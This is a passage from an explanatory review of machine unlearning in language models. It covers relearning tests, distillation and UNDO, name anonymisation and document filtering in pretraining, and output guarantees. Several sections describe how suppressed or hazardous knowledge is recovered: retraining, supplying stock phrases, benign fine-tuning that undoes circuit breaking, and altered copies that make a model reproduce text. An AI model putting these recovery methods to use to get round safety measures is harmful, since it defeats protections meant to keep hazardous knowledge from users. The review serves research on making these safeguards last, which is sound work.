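The scores in the second column are zero even though that training set contains the answers. For example, the model was trained on a pair stating that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but it still couldn't name him when asked who was born there. Language models usually have this difficulty with reversed questions. With only ten authors, each one changes the score by about ten percentage points, but the gap between the two sets is far too large for that to matter.

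Yoon and colleagues then looked at which words the unlearning had suppressed. Most answers begin with a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. Gradient ascent had made the stock phrase much less likely but had affected the name comparatively little. When the researchers supplied the phrase, the model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time, without retraining. Retraining on other authors' names only made the model likely to produce the phrase again.

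A test on Harry Potter gave a similar result, but it's weaker evidence. Training on questions such as "What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?" restored the answers to ten trivia questions about Harry better than training on an essay about him did, even though the essay contained half the answers. GPT-4o rated how well each reply answered the question, and some scores ended up higher than before the unlearning. The base version of Llama 2 isn't specially trained to answer questions, so part of the improvement may come from learning how to do that.

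If suppression works mainly on stock phrases, a developer could vary the phrasing before unlearning. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the questions about forgotten authors. After 50 steps of unlearning on the reworded questions, retraining no longer brought the names back, and neither did supplying the stock phrase. This looks more like erasure, but the retraining questions kept their old form, so they no longer resembled the ones used for unlearning. By the researchers' own theory, this mismatch makes the names less likely to return. Unlearning also badly damaged the model. It gave right answers about authors it should have remembered an average probability of 6%, although this was better than the 0.4% without rewording.

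### What a fast return proves

Yoon and colleagues explain what triggers the recovery, but not where the name comes from. A question about an author from Taipei could not teach a model the name "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti", and the never-taught model never produced it, so the unlearned model must have had it stored. The same reasoning applies to "Hermione Granger", which nobody could guess from text about Harry and Ron. The "Hermione Granger" experiment doesn't show whether subject or form matters more, because the retraining excerpts shared both with the forgotten text.

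The speed at which suppressed knowledge returns is a poor measure of how much of it a model retains. Retraining the same altered model restored 80% of the names or none of them, depending on which questions the researchers used. LoRA also restored the names faster than updating all the weights did. Comparing two unlearning methods by how quickly knowledge returns is fair only if the tester has looked for the best way to recover it from each.

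When retraining recovers nothing, the result is even harder to interpret. Someone who retrained only on other facts about the same authors would have wrongly concluded that the names were gone. The test questions can also miss knowledge that remains. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared six unlearning methods on three models and found that forgotten facts were sometimes easier to recover with multi-step questions than with direct ones.

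This probably doesn't undermine the evidence that the random birthdays were erased. Deeb and Roger retrained and tested on questions in the same form, "When was Aidan Li born?", which should have given any hidden birthdays the best chance to return. They also unlearned each fact in several phrasings, which might have made the removal more thorough, but they did the same with the pretrained facts, and those came back.

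In another of Yoon and colleagues' experiments, refusal was the easiest form of suppression to undo. Models that had learned to decline questions about the ten authors gave nearly all the names again within a few steps of further training. Models altered by gradient ascent or NPO recovered fewer names.

### Copying the model into fresh weights

If suppressed knowledge remains in a model's weights, one remedy is to start again with new weights. In the English-and-Korean experiment, a model that started with random weights and was trained to imitate an English-only model was slow to learn Korean. Lee and colleagues then asked whether this also works when imitating a model whose Korean has only been suppressed.

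Researchers suppressed language models' ability in Korean with gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes a model's predictions as uncertain as possible. They then trained a new model to copy each suppressed model's output probabilities, a process called *distillation*. The copies relearned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed models did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never been trained on Korean.

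When the new model trains on a page about *The Tin Orchard*, it learns to match the suppressed model's probabilities for the next word rather than to predict the word actually on the page. If the suppressed model gives "Morvane" almost no chance, nothing teaches the new model to say her name. But if the suppressed model still gives her name a 9% chance, the new model will learn to do the same. This may be why distillation worked less well for multiplication and division after RMU, which had left more of that skill visible than the best method had (6.8% accuracy, compared with 1.3%).

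The drawback is the cost of training a model from scratch. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging the suppressed model's weights instead of replacing them, and then repairing the damage by distillation. They call this UNDO. Each weight θ becomes

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets the amount of damage and β scales the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212, so most of the damage comes from shrinking the weight. More damage made the removal last better but took longer to repair.

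At its strongest, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning about as well as one retrained without the unwanted material, using 60% to 80% as much compute. That is a modest saving over retraining, and UNDO still takes far more compute than ordinary unlearning. Its bigger advantage is that people need to label only about 0.01% of the training data, whereas retraining requires finding every unwanted page. A company that already plans to distil a large model into one that is cheaper to run could add an unlearning step first with little extra compute.

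The results were weaker on a real model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B and the hazardous subjects in WMDP, shrinking every weight by a quarter. The knowledge became harder to restore, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute the weaker results to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training.

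## Leaving names and documents out of pretraining

Lee and colleagues had to damage and repair Gemma because it had already learned the hazardous material. A developer who is still planning a model can instead leave the material out of its training text. They can remove only the names and keep the surrounding sentences, or remove whole documents.

### Replacing every name with a placeholder

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) removed names from all of the training text. Name-recognition software replaced titles and the names of people, places, organisations, products and events with placeholders such as PERSON184, which combine a type with an identifier. Dates, numbers and pronouns stayed in. A page about Edda Morvane might then begin, "PERSON12 wrote WORK31, in which a surveyor comes home to a valley."

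A name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document, so the model can follow who did what. PERSON12 is probably someone else in the next document, so the model can't collect facts about one person across documents. The software would mistakenly give "Morvane" and "Edda Morvane" different placeholders, though, and a manual check of 50 documents suggested that it misses 10% to 13% of names.

The researchers trained pairs of models, one on the original text and one on the anonymised text, in sizes from 135 million to 3 billion parameters. The table shows scores for a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models.

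| Test | Original text | Anonymised text |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA facts, from memory | 34.7 | 3.9 |
| SQuAD questions, from memory | 33.4 | 1.8 |
| LAMA facts, with a passage in the prompt | 43.2 | 48.5 |
| SQuAD questions, with a passage in the prompt | 55.9 | 59.8 |
| FEVER, checking claims against evidence | 86.9 | 94.7 |

Average recall from memory fell from 34.1% to 2.9%, but the test may account for part of the drop. The standard procedure anonymises the questions too, so "Where was Barack Obama born?" could reach the model as "Where was PERSON74 born?", which nobody could answer. Cohen and colleagues list a version with real names in the questions, where the score is also 2.9%, but they don't discuss this result.

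Removing names later had much less effect. When the researchers took a model trained on ordinary text and trained it further on anonymised text, recall fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%. At least some of these tests probably used real names, since a model could hardly score 28.5% on questions without them.

The anonymised models were better at using information in the prompt. When a search engine supplied passages from Wikipedia, an anonymised model trained on 10 billion tokens scored 44.9 on one set of questions, compared with 35.7 for the same model trained on the original text. Replacing names with random names of the same type raised the score only to 38.1, so disrupting the names doesn't explain the whole benefit.

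### Relations without names

One FEVER example claimed that the actor who played Jack in *Titanic* was born in Los Angeles. One sentence of evidence named the actor and another gave his birthplace. The anonymised model combined them and answered "True", while the ordinary model replied that it did not have enough information. A model can therefore learn what "was portrayed by" and "was born in" mean without learning who portrayed whom. It can also apply those meanings to real names, since restoring the names lowered the FEVER score only from 93.8 to 89.6.

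These tests all supply the relevant text, so they don't show which relations the model has stored. A model could still learn from the anonymised page about Morvane that a surveyor comes home and finds the houses moved ten metres north. It might then describe the plot correctly without linking it to an author or title. Cohen and colleagues did not test for this, although they acknowledge that a description can identify someone without a name.

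They also trained linear probes to identify entities from the models' activations. Accuracy was 78.4% for the ordinary model and 52.1% for the anonymised one. Without a score for an untrained model, it is hard to tell how much of the 52.1% comes from pretraining. As in the white-bear experiment, the probe may only be detecting a name in the prompt.

### Filtering out a hazardous subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) removed documents instead of names. They targeted a hazardous area of biology and measured knowledge of it with the biology questions in WMDP.

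A language model compiled a list of specialist terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91% of the total, stayed in the training data without further checks. A small classifier could then judge whether each of the others was really about the subject. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms, or 8.4% of the main training text. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

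The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to score possible answers without seeing them listed as options, and showed no clear loss of general ability.

They then trained the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted learning it through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining could withstand. Those methods were versions of circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations when the subject comes up.

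Training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' answers. Because the text was not about the hazardous subject, the circuit-broken models must still have had the knowledge that reappeared in their answers.

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at this. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

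O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large amount of training. They expect good training material would be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. They tested only one size of model, mainly with multiple-choice questions. They think filtering works less well against general tendencies, such as toxic language, than against precise facts.

### Slower to learn than a model that never knew

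Two other groups used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens, because a model can learn from fragments in documents on other subjects. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases quoted in English pages.

At 1.8 billion parameters, their token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was less effective, producing a model that did about as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computation.

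Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined document filtering with suppression during pretraining. At regular intervals, they applied gradient ascent to some of the medical documents they had removed. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results at about one billion parameters:

| Treatment | Medical tokens needed |
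|---|---|
| Documents filtered | 0.10 million |
| Documents filtered, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Medical tokens filtered | 0.23 million |
| Documents filtered, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

The study in the first row measured how well a model predicts medical articles, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict. A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of a novel, which is too little text to learn medicine from. The model may mostly be learning the style and vocabulary of medical articles, which makes them easier to predict.

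The last row shows that slow learning in a relearning test does not prove a model lacks the knowledge. The filtered model never trained on the removed documents, but it learned medicine about 20 times faster than a model that had trained against some of them. Suppression can therefore make a model learn more slowly than one that never had the knowledge.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes a similar point mathematically. If filtering removes every harmful sample, the trained weights contain no information about those samples:

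I(D_H; Θ) = 0

D_H is the harmful data and Θ is the trained weights. But this doesn't measure how quickly the model would learn the subject later. In one experiment, a quick change to the attention weights made one model slower to retrain than another without removing any data or changing the model's outputs.

### Text that survives its own deletion

A filter can only remove text it finds. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested a filter that looks for exact copies. They trained a model and collected 50-token passages whose second half it could reproduce exactly from the first, about 150,000 of them for a model with 1.6 billion parameters. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

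The new model could still complete about 40% of the deleted passages. When the researchers deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, the figure fell to about 1%. Many of the remaining completions were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

Near-copies help explain the 40%. For every surviving passage the researchers looked up, they found a near-copy in the original training data that the filter could miss. Memorised text often exists in many slightly different versions. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on another model, many of the memorised passages came from software licences and other boilerplate.

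Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this. They fine-tuned models on altered copies of a recent article, for example with the case of random letters switched. The models could then reproduce the original article, although the fine-tuning data contained no exact copy of it.

Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, examined the same problem for someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song or book. The lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear on lyrics sites, but also in a Python file, a restaurant review and a newspaper report about a flash mob. The researchers found matching passages in at least 147 documents in one training collection. About a fifth of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd matched a collection older than the song, because the lyrics quote a poem from 1910.

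They used keyword search to collect a forget set for 50 works at a time and ran a variant of NPO on six models. On average, the number of passages the models could reproduce fell by 21% for the requested works and by 23% for works that should have been unaffected. Better search would solve only part of the problem. Using the target passages themselves as the forget set suppressed almost all of them, but it also suppressed many other works and damaged some models' general abilities.

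CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on openly licensed photographs, could draw Mickey Mouse. Alkhatib and colleagues report that it also drew a recognisable SpongeBob SquarePants, with yellow skin, two front teeth, a white shirt and a tie. They describe SpongeBob's image as absent from the training data, but they also suggest that some of the licensed photographs contained features of the copyrighted characters, and they print training photographs that show Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Iron Man. The example is good evidence that removing unlicensed pictures doesn't stop a model from drawing a character, but much weaker evidence that a model can draw a character absent from its training data.

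### Controlling what comes out

Alkhatib and colleagues prefer controlling outputs to matching a retrained model, and they want developers to guarantee how often unwanted outputs appear.

One of their reasons is that similar weights can produce very different behaviour. They reversed the signs of some first-layer weights in five image classifiers, which changed the weights as a whole by no more than 2%. Accuracy fell by 12 to 82 percentage points. This is a strong objection to comparing weights, but it doesn't apply to tests such as TOFU's, which compare outputs.

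They also point out that a company could forge proof that it never used someone's data. A training log can show a series of updates based on other data, even if the same updates could have come from the data in question. Even an honestly retrained model may give the unwanted output, as the SpongeBob pictures suggest.

Their alternative needs a rule that marks each answer as acceptable (a = 1) or not (a = 0). Unlearning succeeds if

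P_retain(a = 1) ≥ 1 − α

P_forget(a = 0) ≥ β

Suppose an answer is acceptable if it names the right novelist, and α is 0.05 and β is 0.99. The model must then name the right author for at least 95% of questions about other books, and may name Edda Morvane in at most 1% of questions about hers. The developer can meet these limits with retraining, a filter or any other method.

A guarantee like this can be easy to check. If a tester draws 299 questions about Morvane at random and none of the answers names her, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. That bound applies only if users ask the same kinds of questions as the tester. An attacker will look for unusual questions, which Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge can break the guarantee. The rule also has to cover the right harm. A model that tells users the whole plot of *The Tin Orchard* without naming its author would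 satisfy this rule.

The definition works less well for some of the harms they mention. They say higher grades should mean more desirable outputs. If the grade measures how free an answer is from toxic language, the second condition would require toxic answers on the forget set, unless the developer reverses the scale.

### When the data itself is the problem

Controlling a model's output doesn't address every complaint. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* explains that a person may ask for deletion because a company used their data without consent, in which case it may not matter whether the model ever repeats the data. A filter can even work against the request, since it may need to store the person's details to recognise and block them. Copyright raises a similar difficulty, because the Munich court that ruled on song lyrics treated memorisation in the weights as copying.

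The law doesn't always require deletion, though. In 2019, the European Union's Court of Justice ruled on requests to remove personal information from Google's search results. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Google had to keep the information out of results in the relevant countries but did not necessarily have to delete it from storage. How the right to erasure applies to trained models is unsettled.

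Alkhatib and colleagues accept that guarantees about outputs may not satisfy privacy law, but reply that people want unlearning for many other reasons. They also say that research on preventing training data from being recovered from a model's weights should continue alongside output control. Their disagreement with the defenders of erasure is therefore partly about which goal should be called "unlearning" and receive most of the research effort.

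Controlling a model's output is harder when its weights are openly released. A company that runs its own model can filter every reply and update the filter when someone finds a way around it. Once people can download the weights, they can run the model without the filter or train it further, so a guarantee about the original system no longer applies. The protection can be lost even without a deliberate attack. Ordinary training on Wikipedia text was enough to undo it in the circuit-broken models.
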